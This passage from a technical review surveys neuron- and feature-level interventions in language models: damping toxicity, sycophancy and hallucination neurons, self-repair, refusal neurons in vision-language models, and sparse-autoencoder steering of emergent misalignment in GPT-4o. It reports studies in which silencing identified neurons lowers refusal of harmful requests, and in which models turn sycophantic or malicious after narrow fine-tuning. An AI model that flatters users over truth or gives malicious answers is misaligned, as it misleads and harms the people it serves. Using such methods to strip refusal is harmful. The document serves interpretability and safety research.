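Their alternative, EigenShift, changes the output head, which produces the next-token scores, and leaves the neurons alone. It splits the head's matrix into independent directions, finds those most active just before the model writes a toxic token, and damps them. They report a 58% reduction in toxicity with a rise of 3.62 in perplexity, more than AURA's largest rise in the original tests (1.98). EigenShift beat AURA on their own combined score in four of five models and roughly tied in MPT-7B. That score penalises any change in perplexity,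 including improvements like the one AURA produced in GPT2-XL. They tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the results don't show how larger models would respond.

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, also selected neurons by what they respond to, this time for aggression. They ran a million aggressive and a million friendly texts through four instruct models and looked for neurons that were active mostly on one kind. They then masked or activated 1% to 10% of the neurons, in the whole model or only in its lower, middle or upper layers. The results they highlight are increases in aggression rather than reductions:

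| Model | Aggressive answers before | Highest rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 36% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 19% |

Each figure in the last column is the highest from dozens of combinations of method, layers and share of neurons, so it overstates the typical effect. An increase also doesn't show that the chosen neurons produce aggression, because damaging neurons involved in refusal could have the same result. The smallest model changed least, but the other three are almost the same size and their increases ranged from 10 to 33 points. As with AURA, differences between model families could easily hide an effect of size.

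### Setting a budget for side effects

AURA's factors don't reflect what else a neuron does. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measure this in *CANS*. For each neuron, they calculate a benefit $g_j$, which is how quickly the probability of chosen words changes as the neuron's scaling factor moves away from 1. The chosen words might be insults, to make less likely, or the opening words of a refusal, to make more likely. The researchers also calculate a side effect $F_j$, which is how quickly the same adjustment changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. They generate this text by having the unmodified model continue passages from Wikipedia.

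If $\Delta_j$ is the change in neuron $j$'s scaling factor, CANS solves

$$\max \sum_j g_j \Delta_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac12 \sum_j (F_j + \lambda)\, \Delta_j^2 \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the total budget for side effects and $\lambda$ stops neurons with almost no measured cost from changing enormously. The solution is

$$\Delta_j \propto \frac{g_j}{F_j + \lambda}$$

Suppose two neurons have the same effect on insults, but adjusting the second carries nine times the penalty. If CANS halves the first, it reduces the second by only about 6%. As in the calculation for damping, the penalty grows with the square of the change, so many small changes carry a lower total penalty than a few large ones. CANS therefore adjusts every neuron in the model, most of them slightly.

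Wu and colleagues compared it with AURA and with fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). "Ability" is the average score on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, toxic | Llama-2-7B, ability | Qwen3-4B, toxic | Qwen3-4B, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 36.5 | 19.2% | 74.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 17.8% | 34.6 | 4.5% | 73.9 |
| AURA | 21.5% | 35.2 | 10.8% | 73.0 |
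| CANS | 16.5% | 37.9 | 1.0% | 75.0 |

Without the cost term, CANS picks neurons by their benefit and scales them all equally. When Wu and colleagues used this version to make Llama-3-8B refuse harmful requests, it worked nearly as well as full CANS, but ability fell by 8.6 points instead of 3.6, which shows how much the budget contributes. AURA, used outside its original purpose, eliminated harmful answers in the same model but reduced ability from 68.9 to 12.3, leaving the model barely able to do other tasks.

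The budget protects only the abilities that the ordinary text uses. Wikipedia passages contain few harmful requests, so changing a neuron that matters only for refusal would seem to use almost none of the budget. Feng and colleagues found this kind of side effect in QwQ-32B, where ability tests did not detect the lost refusals. CANS also adds up the effects of changing each neuron separately and ignores how those changes combine. Wu and colleagues tested models with 4 to 8 billion parameters but did not compare sizes within a family.

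### Choosing neurons that work together

In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) found that the combination of units adjusted can matter a great deal. They ranked units in Llama-3.2-3B by how much each was expected to help the model translate from English to French. Even among the top 16, some made the correct word less likely, and the best setting for one unit depended on the activity of another.

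Their method, DSI, starts by changing the highest-ranked units, then recalculates every unit's effect with those changes in place. It then swaps units in or out and adjusts their strengths, for up to 50 rounds. The units are coordinates of the attention heads' outputs, not MLP neurons, and the aim is to switch a behaviour on rather than remove a fault. DSI therefore provides only indirect evidence about controlling toxic language, but the lesson about ranking units one at a time probably applies there too.

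Ernst and colleagues tested 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or picking the fruit from a list, without giving the model instructions or examples. They changed 64 units, under 0.1% of those in the attention heads. The comparison is with function vectors, which steer the model by adding one dense vector to the residual stream at the best layer for each task. The figures are average accuracies on the six tasks whose answer does not appear in the prompt:

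| Model | No change | Function vector | 64 units, ranked once | 64 units, DSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.01 | – | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.87 |

The same number of units worked about equally well in all three models, so the largest did not appear to need more. But the models come from different families, and 3 to 8 billion parameters is a narrow range.

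These tests score only the next token. To test longer text, Ernst and colleagues used 500 concepts for each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with a score that also covers fluency and whether the model followed its instructions. DSI matched older dense methods with 64 units but needed about 1,000 to match recent ones. In Gemma-2-9B, 81 units appeared in more than 80% of the successful interventions they examined, even though the concepts had little in common. Part of each set therefore seems to support writing in general, so damping such a set to remove one concept could weaken many others.

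### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, for example by giving up a correct answer when a user objects. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, tried to reduce sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained a probe to recognise sycophantic answers from the features of a sparse autoencoder, mapped the probe's weights onto the model's neurons, and selected the top 3.2% of neurons in the smaller model and 2.8% in the larger. They then fine-tuned only the weights attached to those neurons.

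The results for the 2-billion-parameter model are mixed. The share of sycophantic answers fell from 91% to 50% on two-choice questions about language-processing research and from 90% to 50% on philosophy questions, but it rose from 50% to 80% on political questions. The model also copied the user's position less on another test but accepted slightly more delusional statements. A score of 50% on a two-choice test may mean the model ignores the user's opinion, but a model that always picked the first option could also score 50%.

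This study is also only loosely about neurons, because the probe's translated weights have one entry for each coordinate of the vector entering the MLP, and the selected units are therefore those coordinates rather than hidden units. Fine-tuning can also change the model's weights by whatever amount reduces the loss, so success at both model sizes would not show that a fixed adjustment works equally well in both.

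MLP neurons may not be the best place to intervene on sycophancy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) describes probing the residual stream, the MLPs and the attention heads, then steering along the resulting directions.

### Hallucination and over-compliance

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) covered the widest range of model sizes in *H-Neurons*. They studied hallucination, or stating false things as if they were true, in six instruct models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model each trivia question ten times, then kept 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always got wrong. For each neuron, they divided the norm of its contribution to the MLP's output during the answer by the norm of the whole output. They then trained a sparse probe on these ratios to tell wrong answers from right ones, and called the neurons whose activity predicted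 a wrong answer H-Neurons.

| Model | Share of neurons | Accuracy, H-Neurons | Accuracy, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 76.9% | 62.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 83.6% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.035% | 78.4% | 61.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001% | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 82.7% | 68.4% |

Detection was better in the larger model of each family, although in Llama, detection using random neurons improved almost as much. The probes also mostly worked on other kinds of questions. One exception was the probe for Llama-3.1-8B, which was right only 43% of the time on questions about things that don't exist.

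Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, give in to mistaken objections and answer harmful requests. The researchers conclude that the neurons represent over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. If so, suppressing them should reduce sycophancy and hallucination together. In Gemma-3-4B, however, sycophancy rose at first and then fell as the factor increased. Gao and colleagues say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control.

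Later tests give more reason for caution. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma-3-4B with stricter labels. Silencing the nine neurons they found lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one percentage point of the fall was specific to the chosen neurons. A cure for hallucination would be expected to raise accuracy. The fall may be partly because they counted refusals as wrong, so a model that admitted ignorance more often would have scored lower.

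Cavus and colleagues also found that, across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons they selected had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the selected set. A sparse probe needs only one neuron from each correlated group and can select a different one when the data change slightly, so damping the selected neurons may leave similar neurons active.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Wu and colleagues found that scaling H-Neurons strongly enough cut hallucinations from 17.75% to 0.25%, but the model's ability score fell from 73.1 to 55.7. CANS cut hallucinations to 0.75% with almost no loss of ability. Some of that improvement may come from the model declining to answer, since "I don't know" was among the answers that CANS made more likely. No method helped much in Qwen3-4B, where the best, H-Neurons, reduced the rate from 32.5% to 28.5%.

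Gao and colleagues report that compliance rose with the scaling factor at an average slope of 3.03 in the three smaller models (4, 7 and 8 billion parameters) and 2.40 in the three larger ones (24, 27 and 70 billion). The larger models were therefore about a fifth less sensitive, which they attribute to greater robustness. But the share of neurons changed was 35 times smaller in Mistral-Small-24B than in Mistral-7B, so only about a tenth as many neurons were scaled, even though the larger model has more of them. That alone would be expected to weaken the response. The two Gemma models are a better comparison because the larger one had the larger share of neurons changed, but the slopes are averaged over three model families, so they don't show whether the larger Gemma model was also less sensitive.

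## How many neurons a behaviour needs and what takes over when they are silenced

When Gurnee and colleagues zeroed one French neuron, the loss on French text rose by 8% in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. The loss on other text hardly changed.

The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with about 43 times as many neurons. This is roughly what would happen if both models used the same share of their neurons for French and each of those neurons contributed equally. But two models are too few to establish a pattern, and rounding alone could put the true ratio between the effects anywhere from 30 to nearly 60.

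The larger model may spread its information about French over more neurons, so that each contributes little. Or the neuron may contribute a good deal, but other parts of the model compensate once it is silenced, which is called self-repair. If the information is spread out, a developer could silence the other neurons too. Self-repair is harder to deal with, because the parts that compensate may look unimportant until someone intervenes. The neuron in the larger model may also have been a poor choice, since the neuron that best detects French isn't necessarily the one the model relies on most.

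### Neurons that share the work

In Llama-3.1-8B, six neurons together make a word beginning with a vowel follow "an". Shilov and colleagues tested every combination of the six, while zeroing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers so that those could not compensate. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

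| Neurons left active | Change in predictions |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest and one partner | 0.07 |
| All except those two | 0.65 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron produces most of the effect alone, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. This can happen even if the other neurons don't respond to its removal. Suppose each of the six neurons adds 2 to the score of words that begin with a vowel. Together they give those words a lead of 12. Removing one neuron lowers the lead to 10, which still gives a probability above 99.99%. A single neuron gives a lead of 2, or a probability of about 88%. Removing the neurons one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them matters.

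Other groups in the same model have no such redundancy. In a group that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the change in predictions from 0.05 to 7.37. The groups also differ in size. Shilov and colleagues found eight neurons for addition, nine for choosing between "is" and "are" after "there", 32 for closing parentheses and 42 for multiplication.

These behaviours may depend on unusually few neurons. Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. On the other prompts, the layers' contributions may depend on larger groups, or on small ones that the search missed.

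### Self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player is known for, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. In their examples, an attention layer two layers later then contributed more to the right answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so it had not learned to compensate from training with parts missing.

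Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned this into a measurement for single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. If nothing compensates, ablating the head should lower the score by that amount, so they define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

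For example, if ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of various families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Ablating a head tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, so when the model rescales the stream to its standard size, it amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to this. Another part comes from neurons that normally oppose the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3.

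A few neurons can make up for much of the effect of a silenced attention head. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most important neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But which neurons compensate depends on the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. A developer therefore can't prevent the compensation by also silencing one fixed set of neurons.

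Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that opposition of this kind explains self-repair in general. They asked four instruct models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues then varied the signal $\lambda$ in these main neurons from 1, its normal value, through 0, where it no longer distinguishes true from false, to −1, the value for the opposite verdict. They measured how much each of 81 later units supported the verdict, and the results fitted a straight line:

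$$E(\lambda) = E_0 + \gamma\lambda$$

A unit with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight. If $E_0 = 1$ and $\gamma = -2$, for example, the unit opposes the verdict by 1 when the main neurons are working normally and supports it by 1 when their signal is gone. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at values in between fairly well.

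If this is right, the units that counteract a neuron are always at work, and ablation releases them rather than switching on a reserve. Damping a neuron, as in the work on toxic language, wouldn't avoid the problem. The response is linear, so damping the neuron halfway would release half the opposition. A developer might be able to predict this opposition, because units whose input weights lined up better with the main neuron's write direction tended to respond more strongly, and anyone can calculate that alignment without running the model.

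The evidence does not show that this is the whole explanation. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task in these four models and selected units whose outputs related to truth or falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical. They attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. However, they replaced the main neurons' values with those from the opposite statement, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream as ablation does.

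Testing components one at a time can miss the ones that compensate when others are silenced. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined this using eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters). Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone separated these eight from the others with an AUROC of only 0.60. Ranking them by how much each head's importance grew after the three main heads were removed gave an AUROC of 0.94.

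None of this establishes that self-repair gets stronger as models grow. Rushing and Nanda found that it occurs at various sizes, which doesn't establish a trend, and Ahmad and colleagues' models are all about the same size. Whether self-repair explains the Pythia result is therefore still an open question. Measuring the French neuron's direct effect in both models could test this. If the direct effect is already tiny in the larger model, that model spreads the neuron's function across more neurons. If the effect is large but the loss barely rises when the neuron is silenced, something is compensating.

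### Refusal in ten vision-language models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, accounted for self-repair when counting the neurons behind refusal. They studied ten models that accept images and text, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. After each search they silenced the neurons they had confirmed and searched again, three times in all. They found 48 to 130 neurons per model for refusing harmful text, or about 0.01% of the total. The first search had found only 38% to 78% of them.

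Two of the model families came in more than one size. The last three columns show how many percentage points the refusal rate fell when the neurons were silenced. The first of these columns uses prompts from the same sources as those used in the search, and the last averages over requests with various images and requests with no image.

| Model | Neurons, first search | Neurons, total | Similar prompts | New prompts | Direct requests |
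|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34 | 48 | 33.0 | 21.0 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55 | 92 | 15.5 | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50 | 73 | 14.5 | 4.5 | 27.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60 | 82 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 43.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 43 | 77 | 18.5 | 11.5 | 48.9 |

In Qwen3-VL, the number of neurons does not rise steadily as the model grows, but their effect shrinks and transfers less well to new prompts. Most of the change occurs between 2 and 8 billion parameters. With 200 new prompts, the gap between 7.5 and 4.5 points is only six answers. On direct requests, the neurons had a larger effect at 32 billion parameters than at 8 billion. In InternVL3.5, the effect also declines slightly on the first two sets of prompts and increases on direct requests.

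Another comparison suggests that the neurons' role may change with model size. Li and colleagues scored refusals in two ways, by asking another model whether the answer was a refusal and by looking for stock phrases such as "I cannot". On the new prompts, stock phrases fell by 22.5 points in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, and real refusals fell by almost as much. In the 32-billion-parameter model, stock phrases fell by 28 points but real refusals by only 4.5. The neurons in the larger model therefore affected the wording at least as strongly, but had much less influence on whether the model refused. The size of this gap also depends on the prompts. In Gemma-4-31B, the fall in real refusals was 9% of the fall in stock phrases on one set of prompts and 97% on another.

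Li and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons depends on how a model was trained to be safe rather than on its size. The counts are weak evidence for this because each search tested at most 500 candidates, whatever the model's size, so a model with many more relevant neurons could still have produced a similar count. The searches also sometimes ended while they were still finding neurons. In Gemma-4-31B, the second search found 29 neurons and the third found 30, so a fourth would probably have found more.

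Some of the neurons found in later searches may also have contributed to refusal all along, rather than acting as backups. Removing the confirmed neurons from the pool made room for candidates that the limit of 500 had previously excluded.

Silencing the neurons had little effect on general ability. Scores on a broad knowledge test changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested on it, and perplexity rose by at most 7.4%.

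For harmful images, the same method found between zero and nine neurons per model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a single neuron accounted for a 40-point drop in refusal on images like those used to find it, but had no effect on new ones. In the eight models where the method found any neurons, refusal on new images changed by at most 6.3 points, sometimes in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues suspect that these neurons respond to superficial patterns in the image collection.

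So none of the ten models had a small set of neurons that reliably controlled refusal of harmful images. Refusal may depend mostly on text. When a harmful photograph was paired with a harmless question, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. Most models refused more often when the image contained harmful writing.

### Neurons that restore or protect refusal

Copying neuron activations from one model to another can also make a model safer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with and without safety training. While the version without safety training wrote its answer, they copied in the activations of selected neurons from the safety-trained version at every token. Copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons reproduced over 90% of the improvement in safety, and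 it also worked on three sets of harmful prompts that they had not used to choose the neurons. Copying those of the same number of random neurons had no effect.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, gave models a little extra safety training that could change only the units they had linked to safety, under 1% of the total. The average success rate of four kinds of attack fell from 65.5% to 2.0% in Llama-3-8B and from 93.5% to 3.0% in Vicuna-13B, with no loss of general ability. The safety units for one language usually overlapped by less than 30% with those for another, so a count based on English prompts may miss most of the units behind refusal in Thai.

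*Tripwire*, by a different team (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), makes the model refuse by holding selected neurons at the activations they normally have on harmful requests. A detector can switch this on only when a request looks harmful, or the developer can leave it on all the time. Usefulness in the table is scored out of 10 on ordinary conversations.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
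| Neurons held | 2,500 (0.23%) | 5,000 (0.14%) |
| Successful attacks, no defence | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Successful attacks, with detector | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Successful attacks, always on | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Usefulness, no defence | 7.40 | 8.23 |
| Usefulness, with detector | 7.36 | 8.14 |
| Usefulness, always on | 5.86 | 7.45 |

The defence worked at least as well in the larger model, although it used a smaller share of the neurons. The models stayed useful mainly because the detector kept the defence from acting on ordinary requests. Without the detector, the usefulness score fell by 21% in the smaller model and 9% in the larger, and the models refused 12.5% and 17.5% of ordinary requests, respectively.

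Redundancy is less of an obstacle when pushing neurons to start a behaviour than when ablating them to stop one. One sufficiently strong route is enough to start a behaviour, but a developer who wants to stop it has to deal with every route that leads to it, including any that self-repair strengthens. This may partly explain why pushing a single neuron can switch a model's language when ablating 200 does not.

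### Why estimates run from 0.01% to 5%

The studies of refusal count different things:

| Study | What counts as a neuron | What the set has to do | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Parts of MLP neurons, attention outputs | Each member lowers refusal on its own | About 0.01% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | Each gated MLP neuron counts as two | Trigger refusal when held active | 0.14% to 0.23% |
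| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Any row or column of a weight matrix | Each member matters on every harmful prompt | Under 1% |
| Chen and colleagues | MLP neurons | Restore 90% of safety together | 2.9% to 5.7% |

How a study defines a neuron can greatly affect which units it finds. In Llama-2-7B, 77% of the units that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues linked to safety were in attention, so a study of only MLP neurons would have missed them.

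The tests for including a neuron differ even more. Li and colleagues count a neuron only if it has a measurable effect by itself. Most of the six neurons that together control the prediction of "an" would fail this test. Chen and colleagues keep adding neurons until the group reaches a target, so their set can include many that contribute little.

The number of neurons needed also depends on what share of the effect they must account for. If a model has 350,000 neurons and each one's contribution to a behaviour is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, the top 440 or so (0.13%) would provide half of the effect, but reaching 90% would take about 92,000 (26%). Real contributions probably fall off differently, but a long tail of minor contributors would always make the number sensitive to the share chosen.

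The same number of neurons can also be a different share of each model. Chen and colleagues used 20,000 neurons in each of the three models, which is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama-2-7B but 2.9% in Gemma-7B, because Gemma has about twice as many.

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026), the widest comparison by size, found that a fixed 0.1% of MLP neurons affected refusal in eight instruct models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the effect was not clearly weaker in the largest. But 0.1% is about 130 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and about 2,300 in Llama-3.1-70B. Li and colleagues' limit on candidate neurons instead kept the number roughly constant across models, and on most of their prompts the effect was smaller in larger models. Both results would make sense if refusal involves more neurons in a larger model.

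How fast the number grows is less clear, because none of these studies looked for the smallest set of neurons that has the same effect in each model of one family. Results for the two Qwen2.5 models in *Tripwire* suggest that the number may grow more slowly than the model. The larger model has 3.3 times as many neurons as the smaller one, and a set twice as large was enough to protect it.

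## Controlling behaviour with learned features

Some behaviours involve thousands of neurons, most of which also have other functions. A developer can train a second network, called a learned dictionary, to find directions in the model's activity that correspond to single features, and then change the activity along those directions instead of adjusting the neurons. The two main kinds are the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and the transcoder.

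### How the dictionaries work

An SAE reads a vector $\mathbf{x}$ from the model, usually the residual stream after one layer. It turns the vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write the two steps as

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

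Each entry $f_i$ is the activation of one learned feature (also called a latent). Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. The feature contributes $f_i \mathbf{d}_i$ to the rebuilt vector, as a neuron contributes its activation times its write direction.

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. One version, TopK, keeps only the $K$ largest. Another, JumpReLU, keeps every entry above a threshold that the SAE learns separately for each feature. Training a JumpReLU SAE minimises

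$$L = |\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}\|_0$$

where $\|\mathbf{f}\|_0$ is the number of active features. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second charges $\lambda$ for each feature the SAE uses. Without a limit on active features, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions could copy its input perfectly and learn nothing meaningful. In *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), for example, the SAEs for a 27-billion-parameter model have 81,920 features for a stream of 5,120 dimensions, but use only 50 or 100 of them at each token.

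A transcoder has the same two steps but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and is trained to predict that layer's output $\mathbf{y}$, so its reconstruction error is $|\mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}|^2$. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE describes the contents of a vector. A transcoder is in effect a wider, sparser copy of the MLP. Like a neuron, each of its features has an input direction that activates it and an output direction that it writes. McDougall and colleagues also add a direct linear path from input to output, so that the features do not have to represent the linear part of the MLP's behaviour.

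### Changing one feature

The rebuilt vector is never exact. If researchers changed one feature and passed the rebuilt vector on to the next layer, they would also delete everything the SAE had failed to capture, and the model would get worse even if the change itself was harmless. They can avoid this by calculating the error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and adding it back. Holding feature $i$ at a chosen value $c$, which researchers call clamping, then gives

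$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + (c - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The error cancels out, leaving only a shift along the decoder direction. Researchers can also add a fixed dose $\alpha\mathbf{d}_i$, as they do with neurons. Clamping and dosing can have opposite effects. Clamping at 5 weakens a feature whose activation is 8 and strengthens one whose activation is 0, while a positive dose strengthens the feature in both cases.

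The Qwen Team used this kind of push on a Qwen3 model that had answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. They ranked the features by their activation on the faulty answer, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

### From a one-layer model to GPT-4o

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) applied SAEs with between 512 and about 131,000 features to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Activating a feature for Arabic script made the model write Arabic, and activating another made it write base64, a way of encoding data as text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) applied SAEs with 1, 4 and 34 million features to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not published. When the researchers clamped a feature for the Golden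 Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Both papers showed that learned features can cause behaviour, but removing a fault without damaging anything else is a stricter test.

OpenAI has studied a fault of this sort in GPT-4o, called emergent misalignment. If developers fine-tune the model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, it also starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after this fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the model with the top-ranked features.

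Wang and colleagues got the strongest control from a feature they call the toxic persona. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from nine misaligned versions suppressed them. They changed the vector by up to about half its typical length, which is comparable to the 31% needed for Liu's multiplication neuron. However, they allowed changes that made up to 10% of the answers incoherent, which would hardly be acceptable in a commercial product.

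Fine-tuning on 200 good examples was an easier repair, and it completely suppressed the misalignment in the model that had learned insecure code. The feature may be more useful as a warning, because its activation separated misaligned models from the others and sometimes rose before the test questions revealed a problem. In a separate experiment, emergent misalignment generally increased with model size once the models were large enough to answer coherently. The steering results are for GPT-4o, so they don't show whether larger models are also harder to correct.

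OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activation had fallen most. Several related to a helpful assistant and had a causal link to good behaviour. Bad training therefore weakened some features as well as strengthening others, so turning down only the toxic persona may leave part of the change in place.

A feature whose activation changes a lot need not cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimate how much each direction contributed to a given answer:

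$$\delta_i = -(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{a} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the model's activation vector at one token, $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is its average over many prompts, and $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the loss on that answer. A feature scores highly if adding more of its direction would make the answer more likely and the prompt already contains more of that direction than usual. They subtracted the score for a good answer from the score for a bad answer to the same prompt, and averaged over 35 such pairs. The top 100 features by this measure included more that could change the behaviour than the top 100 by difference in activation. The measure still relies on a local gradient, so it would probably miss a unit like the multiplication neuron, whose gradient is very low.

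They repeated the search for a different fault, in which a model endorses a user's beliefs when it should not. The same feature ranked first in both searches. Adding its direction increased misaligned answers by 53% and undue endorsement by 40%, more than adding that of any other feature they tested. In ordinary text, the feature is most active on heated political argument. Adjusting it might therefore reduce both faults, but would probably also change how the model writes about politics.

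### Dictionaries for larger open models

The largest open model with a published dictionary appears to be DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released two SAEs for it in 2025. According to Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, steering had no useful effect until R1 had written its usual opening, something like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Goodfire thinks the model treats this opening as part of the prompt because nearly all of its reasoning begins this way.

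For some features, increasing the dose first produced the new behaviour, then brought back the original one, and only then made the text incoherent. In Liu's account of single neurons in smaller models, by contrast, the changed behaviour persists until the text becomes incoherent. Goodfire suggests that a reasoning model may detect that its internal state is disturbed and correct itself, but has not tested this systematically. If this explanation is right, models that reason at length could be harder to control whatever their size.

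Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes an SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters. The company used the SAE to turn features up and down while the model was reasoning. The demonstrations don't include success rates or measurements of side effects, so they show only that steering with features is possible at this size.

Goodfire has also released the dictionaries described in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Other collections cover smaller models more thoroughly. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to a million features in selected layers. Qwen-Scope covers every layer of seven Qwen models, from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters.

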